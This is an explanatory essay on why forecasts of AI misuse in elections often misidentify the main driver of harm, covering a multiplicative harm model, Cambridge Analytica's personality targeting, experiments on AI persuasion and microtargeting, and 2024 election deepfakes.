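# Why public forecasts of AI misuse often name the wrong main driver

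## What a misuse forecast claims, and what counts as its main driver

A misuse forecast is a public prediction that people will use an AI system to cause a stated harm in a stated way. Researchers, officials and journalists have made many since the late 2010s, most often about politics. Some warned that advertisers would sway voters by tailoring ads to their personality types, a fear that came largely from stories about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Others expected fake videos to disrupt the 2024 elections, or text generators like OpenAI's GPT-2 to fill the web with propaganda. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

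Someone who forecasts AI misuse predicts both a harm and a mechanism, the steps by which the misuse would cause that harm. But a harm can occur in a way nobody warned about, and a much-discussed technique can spread widely without doing much damage.

Most of these forecasts involve either language models or deepfakes. A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers build one by running enormous amounts of data through layers of simple connected units. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. This takes weeks or months, and further training then fits the model to particular uses. A deepfake is video, image or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Deepfakes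 first appeared in large numbers in late 2017, when people posted face-swapped pornographic videos on Reddit.

### The claims inside one sentence

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) is a good example of a misuse forecast. The report has 26 authors and grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. In one of its political scenarios, individuals are "targeted in swing districts with personalised messages" to affect how they vote.

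That sentence contains three claims: someone will send such messages, the messages will change some votes, and they will do so because they are personal, not because there are more of them or a bigger advertising budget behind them. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the third. An investigator who catches a campaign sending AI-tailored messages has shown that the misuse occurs, but not yet whether it worked or why.

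A forecaster can be wrong about the mechanism, timing or size of a harm. In an error of mechanism, the harm happens for reasons other than the ones the forecaster gave. In an error of timing, the predicted steps happen, but earlier or later than forecast. In an error of size, the steps happen roughly on schedule but do far less or far more damage than predicted.

A forecast that is wrong only about timing can easily look wrong about the mechanism. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their window ended in February 2023. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, spoke of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which extends the window to 2028. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the general public capable text generation. Anyone who scored the swing-district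 scenario at the five-year mark would have done so about three months after most campaigners first had a convenient tool for it, so finding no cases would have been poor evidence about the mechanism.

In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues call an AI system efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. They argue that systems with both properties let more people carry out an attack, let each of them do it more often, and make more targets worth attacking. Their recurring example is spear phishing, which is fraud by messages written for one particular victim. It works better than mass phishing but takes skilled labour, and automation would reduce the amount needed.

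Most of this concerns the cost of making an attempt. Whether the attempt reaches anyone, and whether it changes anything, are separate questions. The paper says it is unclear how far political bots succeed in shaping opinion, notes that propaganda does not need AI to be effective, and describes its scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Readers who later treated the scenarios as predictions dropped that caveat.

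### From attempts to harm

For misuse that works by deceiving or persuading people, the usual chain runs from attempts to reach, then to belief, then to effect:

H = N × r × b × e

The harm over some period is H = N × r × b × e, where N is the number of attempts, r is the average number of people who see each one, b is the share of those people who believe it, and e is the harm per believer. Suppose a group publishes 1,000 false posts about a candidate in a year. An average of 80 people read each post, 5% of them believe it, and 2% of those believers change their vote as a result. The harm is 1,000 × 80 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 80 changed votes.

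The last factor, e, counts only votes that would otherwise have gone another way. Simon and Altay quote a review by Budak and colleagues, who found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated "among a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek out such information". These readers may believe nearly everything they see and still vote as they would have anyway, in which case b is high but e is close to zero.

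Every step behind the 80 votes is necessary, since H is zero if N, r, b or e is zero. Asking whether the harm would vanish without a given step therefore cannot show which step is most to blame, just as nobody can say whether a field owes its area more to its length or to its width. People who blame text generators are right that there would be no harm without posts, but people who blame social media platforms are right that the same is true of readers.

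The main driver of a harm is the factor whose change accounts for most of the change in the harm over a stated period. Climate scientists already use "driver" this way. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, named GDP per person and population growth "the strongest drivers" of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over the last decade. Emissions equal population times GDP per person times energy per unit of GDP times carbon per unit of energy. All four factors are necessary, but the panel singled out two because their growth contributed most to the change in emissions.

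Since the factors in the chain multiply, so do their changes, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

change in ln H = change in ln N + change in ln r + change in ln b + change in ln e

Suppose the following year the invented group gets a language model and publishes 10,000 posts. Feeds are crowded, so each post reaches 10 readers instead of 80. Belief and effect stay the same.

| Factor (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio | Change in logarithm |
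|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, N | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | +2.30 |
| Reach per attempt, r | 80 | 10 | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| Belief, b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect, e | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm, H (changed votes) | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | +0.22 |

Attempts rose tenfold, but harm rose only 1.25 times. Attempts drove the increase, since nothing else went up, but the fall in reach cancelled about nine-tenths of their effect on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who predicted that ten times the posts would cause ten times the harm would have identified the right mechanism but overestimated the harm by a factor of eight.

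Doing the same sum in votes gives different accounts of the same two years, depending on which factor changes first. If the number of posts changes first, attempts add 720 votes and reach then takes away 700. If reach changes first, it takes away 70 votes and attempts then add 90. With logarithms the order makes no difference, but no factor may be zero, so the method cannot handle a harm that appears for the first time or a ban that works completely.

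### Bottlenecks

The sum doesn't explain why a factor changed. A second invented group can write 1,000 posts a month but has only enough accounts and followers to get 200 of them seen. With a language model it could write 10,000, but readers would still see only 200. If it doubled its distribution instead, they would see 400.

In the logarithmic account of the first choice, attempts rose by 2.30 and reach per post fell by 2.30. The rise caused the fall, because the extra posts competed for the same 200 places. Distribution is the bottleneck here, meaning the step that limits the whole chain, so that improving the other steps changes little. Writing extra posts is wasted effort in this case, but making posts more convincing would still help, because those that get through would persuade more readers. Bottlenecks can also shift. If the group doubled its distribution three times, to 1,600 places,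 its 1,000 posts would no longer fill them, and a language model would then be very useful to it.

A factor can be small without being a bottleneck. In the plain formula, doubling N doubles H whether e is one in fifty or one in a million. A tiny e keeps the forecast harm tiny, but extra attempts are wasted only where another step caps them. Showing that a cap exists requires evidence about how the factors respond to each other, not just a low value for one of them.

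### A forecast checked premise by premise

In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay broke down three popular forecasts in much this way, though without algebra. The forecasts were that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of election misinformation. The article is an excerpt from their longer paper, published by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

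The quantity forecast rests on three premises: AI helps producers of misinformation more than it helps reliable sources, the output reaches people and holds their attention, and it persuades them. Simon and Altay thought the first was hard to measure and granted it, even supposing for the sake of argument that people would use AI only to mislead. They gave the most weight to reach, which they called "the main bottleneck". Voters in an election already have more messages than they can attend to. More misinformation has an effect only if it was in short supply or some demand for it was unmet, and Simon and Altay saw little sign of either. Anyone can mislead with an old picture or a slowed-down video, and people who want falsehoods can easily find them.

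The quality forecast is that more lifelike fakes will fool more people. Simon and Altay replied that cheapfakes, misleading media made without AI, are usually good enough for that purpose. They also argued that audiences judge media by its source, so a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary user.

To personalise a message, the sender needs current data about an individual, a message that suits them, a way to deliver it to them, and a moment of their attention. AI makes the message cheap to produce but doesn't change the cost of delivering it. Tailoring may not add much anyway. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, whose experiments Simon and Altay cite, found that messages from the language model GPT-4 were persuasive, but that microtargeting them made no statistically detectable difference overall. Campaigns may not even try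 to personalise messages with AI. Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the US Democrats, found in a review of 2024 that most teams had used AI only for small jobs such as drafting emails and social posts.

Decent evidence supports the emphasis on reach. Bengio and colleagues report that distributing content often costs more than generating it, and that AI companies investigating influence operations (organised, usually concealed efforts to shape public opinion) found little evidence that people widely shared the material. They also report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the share of items rather than views and misses any AI-written text that passed for human.

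The laboratory evidence also fits. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI-written messages on policy issues moved people by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. The marginal effect of AI on belief, meaning what it adds beyond existing tools, was therefore close to nil in both. The researchers also put the messages in front of participants, so the experiments measured only the effect on people already reached. Chen and colleagues, quoted in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that exposure costs and audience sizes currently limit AI persuasion outside such experiments.

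Still, calling reach *the* main bottleneck may go too far, given a result in that same paper. Aggarwal and colleagues exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. That campaign had about as much reach as anyone could want. If votes still hardly changed, belief or effect must also have been very low, and a propagandist who solved the distribution problem would gain little. If anything, this strengthens Simon and Altay's doubts about the size of the harm, but it makes their ranking of the steps look less secure.

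Simon and Altay called the empirical record thin and warned against reading their article as proof that AI poses no risk to elections. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (2026), Simon still held that people overestimate AI's influence on election outcomes, "for now". The part of their argument most likely to become outdated is about how messages reach voters. When they wrote the article, no AI or platform company had announced plans to let political actors send tailored messages through a chatbot's own replies. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that many companies were beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats, at a time when 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Product advertising differs from political campaigning, and the law in many countries might keep the two separate. But if political advertisers gained access to those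 conversations, they could reach voters one at a time without competing for space in a crowded feed.

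## Personality-targeted political advertising and Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy SCL, told the *Observer* and the *New York Times* that SCL's subsidiary Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of about 50 million people without their consent. He said the firm had used the data to model people's personalities and "target their inner demons" with political ads. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and many people concluded that it had helped him win. The firm's executives, who had services to sell, had likewise been telling clients that the technique worked.

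Psychographic microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a person according to their inferred personality traits. The allegation involved harm to the privacy of the people whose data the firm held, and to elections if the ads had changed votes. Officials took both seriously. In July 2018 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced a criminal prosecution of SCL Elections and sent warning letters to 11 political parties. Its head, Elizabeth Denham, said that trust in "the integrity of our democratic processes" was at risk.

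The firm certainly got the data. For the ads to change votes, it also had to infer personalities from the data, write matching ads that worked better than ordinary ones, and reach enough voters who would otherwise have voted differently.

### One quiz and 87 million people

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality quiz. Users gave it permission to read their Facebook data. Facebook also let the app read data about their friends, unless those friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. About 300,000 people used the app, according to the ICO's (2020) letter closing its investigation. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 per user.

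Facebook cut back apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 but gave existing apps a grace period. In May, Kogan asked to keep his access beyond May 2015. Facebook refused on the grounds that this would break its terms of service, but left the app running in the meantime. About four weeks later, Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell data to SCL. The first batches, in autumn 2014, covered about 2.1 million US voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million.

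### Personality from likes

Research supported the idea that Facebook activity reveals personality. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers, most of whom had taken a personality questionnaire. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people could "like" on Facebook. They compressed those columns into 100, fitted regressions to predict each trait from those 100 numbers, and checked the predictions on people left out of the fitting.

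The model told Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. This means that, given one randomly chosen member of each party, it picked out which was which 85% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Personality was harder. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness (a taste for novelty and ideas) and 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other three traits in the standard five-trait model. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r puts a person on the correct side of the average with probability

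1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An advertiser who used Facebook likes to sort voters into introverts and extraverts would classify about 63% of them correctly and put more than a third in the wrong group.

The model may have tracked the underlying trait of openness better than the correlation of 0.43 suggests, because errors in the questionnaire lower the measured correlation. When people take the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that likes were roughly as informative about openness as the questionnaire itself. But later work hasn't improved much on these figures. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 across the five traits.

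The model's best political prediction from likes was party preference, which would also have been the least useful to a campaign, because American campaigns could already estimate it from voter files.

### Ads that match the trait

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, took the next step and tested ads matched to personality on Facebook. In the first of three studies, they advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women. They used Facebook likes to identify likely introverts (who liked "Stargate", for example) and likely extraverts ("Making People Laugh"), and wrote ads for each type. In each group, some women saw ads written for their supposed type and others saw ads written for the opposite type.

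Women who saw matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click. The retailer made about 15 sales per 100,000 women shown matching ads and 10 per 100,000 shown mismatched ones, so it had to show matching ads to roughly 19,000 women to gain one more sale. In the second study, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app when its ad matched their level of openness. In the third, a tailored ad for a puzzle game produced about 1.2 times as many installs per viewer as the company's usual ad. None of the studies involved a candidate or a vote.

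*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, 2018) argues that these studies were not true randomised experiments. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members of it see each ad, favouring people it predicts will respond to that ad. The women who saw the matching ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one. If they were already more likely to buy, the matching ad would appear to work better even if its wording made no difference.

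In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and her co-authors accepted that ad-delivery software can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Both groups saw both kinds of ad, so the result could not have come from one ad being better or one audience buying more. But the design can't rule out bias specific to how the software delivers a particular ad to a particular audience.

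Matz and colleagues' published figures give some reason to worry about the second study. In the low-openness audience, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched ad only 8,926. In the high-openness audience, the two ads reached nearly equal numbers of people, and the matching ad produced slightly fewer installs per viewer, a difference that chance could explain. The whole advantage came from the audience with uneven delivery. That doesn't prove the software chose different kinds of people, and the groups in the first study were close in size. But recent work still supports the objection. In *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests*, Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues (2025) found that studies using the platforms' own comparison tools lack true random assignment and can't establish cause.

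### What the regulator found

The ICO seized 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and tried to reconstruct what SCL had done. The ICO letter describes SCL's methods as mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". Most of the data science relied on free software libraries. SCL's staff tried several standard models and kept whichever predicted best.

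Much of the data was ordinary too. SCL bought voter files and consumer records from commercial suppliers, then matched Kogan's data to them by name, date of birth and location. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, a figure the ICO thought may have been exaggerated. An inventory from September 2015 lists about 500 consumer data points per person for 160 million people, but only ten psychographic data points per person for 30 million. The ICO also judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some SCL employees also doubted the predictions, and worried that the company's public statements did not match its work.

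None of this shows that the ads failed. Common software can make useful predictions, and the ICO was investigating data protection and didn't measure persuasion. It suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, and it found signs that SCL had applied similar personality models to Republican National Committee data. But it couldn't establish whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. Some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused interviews.

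In its letter, the ICO ruled out the popular story that Kogan's voter data was used in the Brexit referendum, because the data covered Americans. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the British press had misreported a letter of limited scope as though it settled every question about the Leave campaigns. At a later UK Parliament hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan told Denham that new material from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, seemed potentially to undermine part of her findings. The letter is good evidence about the firm's tools but much weaker evidence about what its clients did with the results.

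### Can campaigns change votes at all?

Even a well-matched ad reaches voters who have already heard a great deal about the election. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, published in the 2018 volume of the *American Political Science Review*. In experiments of this kind, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to contact, and researchers later compare the candidate choices of voters who were and weren't chosen. Forty of the 49 came from earlier research. Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation whose staff spoke to voters at their doors.

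In general elections, the average effect was zero in both the 40 older experiments and the nine new ones. A rival campaign's replies can't explain this, because a rival wouldn't have known which voters were in which group. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, by election day, voters have a party label to guide them and have already taken in all the arguments they want to. Most of the evidence concerned mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best guess for online and television ads was also zero, but it rested on fewer studies.

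They found several exceptions. Contact many months before an election often changed people's answers at the time, but the change faded before they voted. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. They also sometimes persuaded people in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side worked hard to find voters who might be persuaded.

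Working America targeted voters successfully by running experiments early in the campaign, seeing which kinds of voters changed their minds, and sending its canvassers to more of them. In a short summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. So choosing the right people can matter a lot, but Working America chose them by how similar voters had responded, without guessing anyone's personality.

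Later research has provided some of the missing evidence on digital ads. *Don't Panic (Yet)* describes an experiment in which Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied an eight-month ad campaign and found minimal effects overall, but small differences in turnout. They concluded that even large digital campaigns are likely to have modest effects of this kind.

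Even a small effect could have mattered in 2016, when Trump's victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes across three states. An experiment can easily miss an effect that small, so these studies can't prove that Cambridge Analytica changed nothing. They do make a large effect very unlikely, and ordinary advertising could just as well have produced a small one.

### Testing the tailoring by itself

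Measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing a tailored message with a good untailored one. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested a set of policy ads on one sample, trained a model to predict which ad would work best on whom, and tried the model's choices on new participants. In their first study, targeting beat the alternatives by an average of 70% or more, though mostly on one of two policy issues. But using several facts about a person worked no better than using one, which David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News gave "just as much persuasive advantage". A campaign that already knows a voter's party may therefore gain very little from also knowing whether she is an introvert.

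Language models made it possible to write a new message for each reader instead of picking one from a set. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested GPT-4's political messages on 8,587 participants and found no detectable gain from tailoring them. Some participants read a message fitted to their own demographic and political details, some one fitted to the wrong details, and some the best general message. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages did not clearly do better than a single generic one, though AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

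The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding from this that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one prompting method, and had tailored messages to demographics, not personality. They thought their result might be a lower bound on what language models could do.

The largest test came a year later, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the discussion, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

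The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. They gave the model a participant's opinion and reasons in advance, trained it on conversations paired with personal details, or used those details to select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by about 9 points, so personal data accounted for only a small part of the effect.

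Other changes usually did more:

| Change to the AI system | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Reply selection trained for persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reply selection trained for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

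Reply selection is a form of post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn for likely persuasiveness and picked the highest-scoring one. This made open models much more persuasive, but with commercial models, which developers had already trained heavily, the gain was only slightly larger than the gain from personalisation. The 3.50-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed.

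The persuasive systems all made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't assign the number of claims at random, so some of this association may reflect other differences between the conversations. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims.

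The study did not test Cambridge Analytica's exact method, because the researchers never gave a model inferred personality traits. The 0.43 points also measure only the gain from having someone's data in advance, which is the part of personalisation that a data harvest would supply. A chatbot without that data can still adapt to what a person says, which may be part of why conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

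### Results that favour personalisation

Some researchers who did match messages to personality found that this made them more persuasive. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed people political ads that fitted their level of openness to varying degrees. Across four studies, people rated better-matched ads as more persuasive, and a language model could produce the matching versions. Carrella and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, also targeted openness, using real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. Matching ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

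Simchon and colleagues called their effects "rather small" but calculated that matching could persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of an ad passed the midpoint of a five-point scale. That many extra votes would be enough to decide many elections, but someone can find an ad persuasive and still vote as they always do. Matz and colleagues counted cosmetics purchases, which aren't votes either but do require people to act, and found that matching gained about 5 per 100,000.

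*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger effect. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those details had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. An increase of that size would raise a 30% chance to about 44%.

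That comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is an AI and also has personal information about the participant. Without that information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that personalisation helped, but the experiment was small, and a significant result may differ little from a non-significant one. Language models can also out-persuade people for reasons unrelated to tailoring, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that they could beat specialists.

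Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured and what they compared it with.

| Experiment | Message tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first study | Extraversion, inferred from likes | Ad for the opposite type | Purchases | 1.54 times as likely |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Best general message | Agreement with a policy | None detected |
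| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons, demographics | AI without the personal data | Agreement with a position | 0.43 points |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Ads that matched less well | Ratings of the ads | Small |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Human without the personal data | Agreement after a debate | 81% higher odds |

Comparing a matched ad with a mismatched one can exaggerate the benefit of matching, because the mismatched ad may put people off. A campaign deciding whether to buy personality data needs to know whether a matched ad works better than its best ordinary ad. The experiments that come closest to that comparison found the smallest advantages. But they mostly matched ads to demographics and opinions, so personality matching could still have a modest effect that nobody has measured properly.

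### What drove each harm

The main driver of the privacy harm was Facebook's loose control over what outside apps could collect. If Kogan's app could have read only its own users' data, it would have covered about 300,000 people, less than half of one percent of the 87 million. The personality model had no effect on how many people's data the app could collect. Belief in the model played a part, because SCL wanted personality scores and Kogan set up his company mainly to supply them. But any developer with a popular app and another reason to want the data could have used the same permission.

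The evidence suggests that other factors matter more for persuasion than matching messages to personality. In general elections, party loyalty leaves little room for any message to persuade, and campaigns have done better by running experiments to find persuadable voters. Testing ads also helps. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined 617 ads that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In conversations with AI, a model's training and the amount of information it offers have usually mattered more than the information it has about the listener.

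A similar forecast appeared soon after the November 2026 midterms, in which candidates had run AI-made ads. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, predicted that data AI companies had gathered during the campaign would help them aim future ads at "hyper-specific audiences". That could well happen, but narrower audiences won't necessarily produce more votes. In the Tappin experiments, extra facts about people added nothing. The data would be more valuable if they showed which voters had changed their minds after seeing which ads, which is close to what Working America learned from its experiments. Clicks would be a poor substitute, because the matching ads in the beauty retailer's campaign sold more without getting more clicks.

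## Deepfakes meant to deceive voters

People who feared personality-targeted advertising expected it to work by sending different messages to different voters, while those who feared deepfakes thought a single video might be enough. In a 2019 *California Law Review* article, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described deepfakes as a threat to privacy, democracy and national security, and illustrated this with scenarios about public figures. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that this picture of the threat helped shape nearly a decade of research.

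The warnings intensified before 2024, when about half the world's population could vote in major elections. That January, the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk. *Don't Panic (Yet)* quotes a forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of respondents were concerned about AI-made fake content.

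AI mainly helps with making a deepfake. For the deepfake to decide an election, someone also has to release it at a decisive moment, ideally too late for a convincing rebuttal. It then has to reach enough voters, and enough of them have to believe it and change their vote or stay at home as a result.

This forecast doesn't depend on there being many fakes, unlike the fear that AI would flood voters with propaganda. In the formula H = N × r × b × e, N could be one if the fake reaches a great many people and many of them believe it and act on it. Counting fakes is therefore a poor test of the risk, because the forecasters would still be right if a thousand fakes failed and one succeeded in a close race.

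### Slovakia and New Hampshire

A Slovak case from 2023 comes closest to the forecast. Two days before the parliamentary election, during a media silence, an audio recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. Fact-checkers flagged it as a fake based on context, not detection software. Šimečka's party came second, about five percentage points behind Smer.

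Someone released a fake recording at close to the best possible time, people heard it, and the target lost. For the recording alone to have kept Progressive Slovakia out of first place, it would have had to make about one voter in 40 switch directly from that party to Smer. That isn't impossible, but there is no good evidence that it happened. The timing makes it hard to find out, because a fake released too late for a rebuttal also leaves pollsters too little time to compare voters who heard it with voters who didn't.

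In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received automated phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. Reporting and a law-enforcement subpoena revealed who was responsible, and the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined the perpetrator $6 million. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that the trick worked only on people who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them to stay at home. The evidence again covers how the calls were made, when they went out and their reach, but nobody knows how many people believed them. Biden won the primary, so the calls did not change the result, though they may have kept some people from voting.

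Both fakes were audio, but most researchers had prepared for video. Raza looked at the 2024 national elections in the United States, India, Indonesia and Britain, as well as the European Union's, and found no documented case of a fake video changing a result.

### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is *WIRED* magazine's collection of 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether the people behind each use meant to deceive anyone, then estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI.

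They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among the 74 political ones. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material, not to mislead anyone. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters so that the government couldn't retaliate against real ones.

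Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that anyone could have made a similar version of each deceptive item for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring a voice actor, a video editor or someone good at Photoshop. Often people spent less. An editor in India cut the word "not" out of a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so he appeared to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Cheapfakes like this one were far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American charity that logged known misinformation about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

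This is good evidence that deceivers didn't need AI, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference to them. A few hundred dollars is a lot for a volunteer who wants to make 50 fakes, even if it is trivial for a political party. The ratios also count only items noticed by fact-checkers, who are more likely to miss a good fake than a bad one.

The sample is small too. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months from the presidential election, and that a Purdue University team that also counted posts by ordinary users had found just under 500 going back to 2017. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that about 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were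 AI-made. On a platform that size, 12% would be far more than 500 images. The databases hold only the few that somebody thought worth reporting. Since an alarming fake makes a better story than a harmless meme, the true share of deceptive items may well be lower than half.

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's review of the 2024 evidence, similarly argues that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI did. It also cites research that bears on the last step of the chain, from belief to vote. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If removing a false belief changes few votes, planting one may not change many either. The comparison isn't perfect, because a false accusation can leave a bad impression that survives the correction.

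### What AI was for in Taiwan and India

Collections of known cases show what people made, but not why or what they decided against. To find out, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people for *Generative Propaganda* (2025), 35 in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and 37 in India just after the election that ended in June 2024. The Taiwanese interviewees were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against manipulation. In India the researchers also interviewed people who produce political content, such as influencers, consultants and advertisers.

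The fact-checkers and officials in both countries had expected AI to bring mainly deceptive attacks on candidates, but these were a small share of what they saw. To describe what the fact-checkers and officials saw, Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flattered the subject and whether they hid the use of AI.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a clone of a candidate's voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
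| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene | "Deep fakes" in a narrower sense than usual, such as a speech altered to add something controversial |

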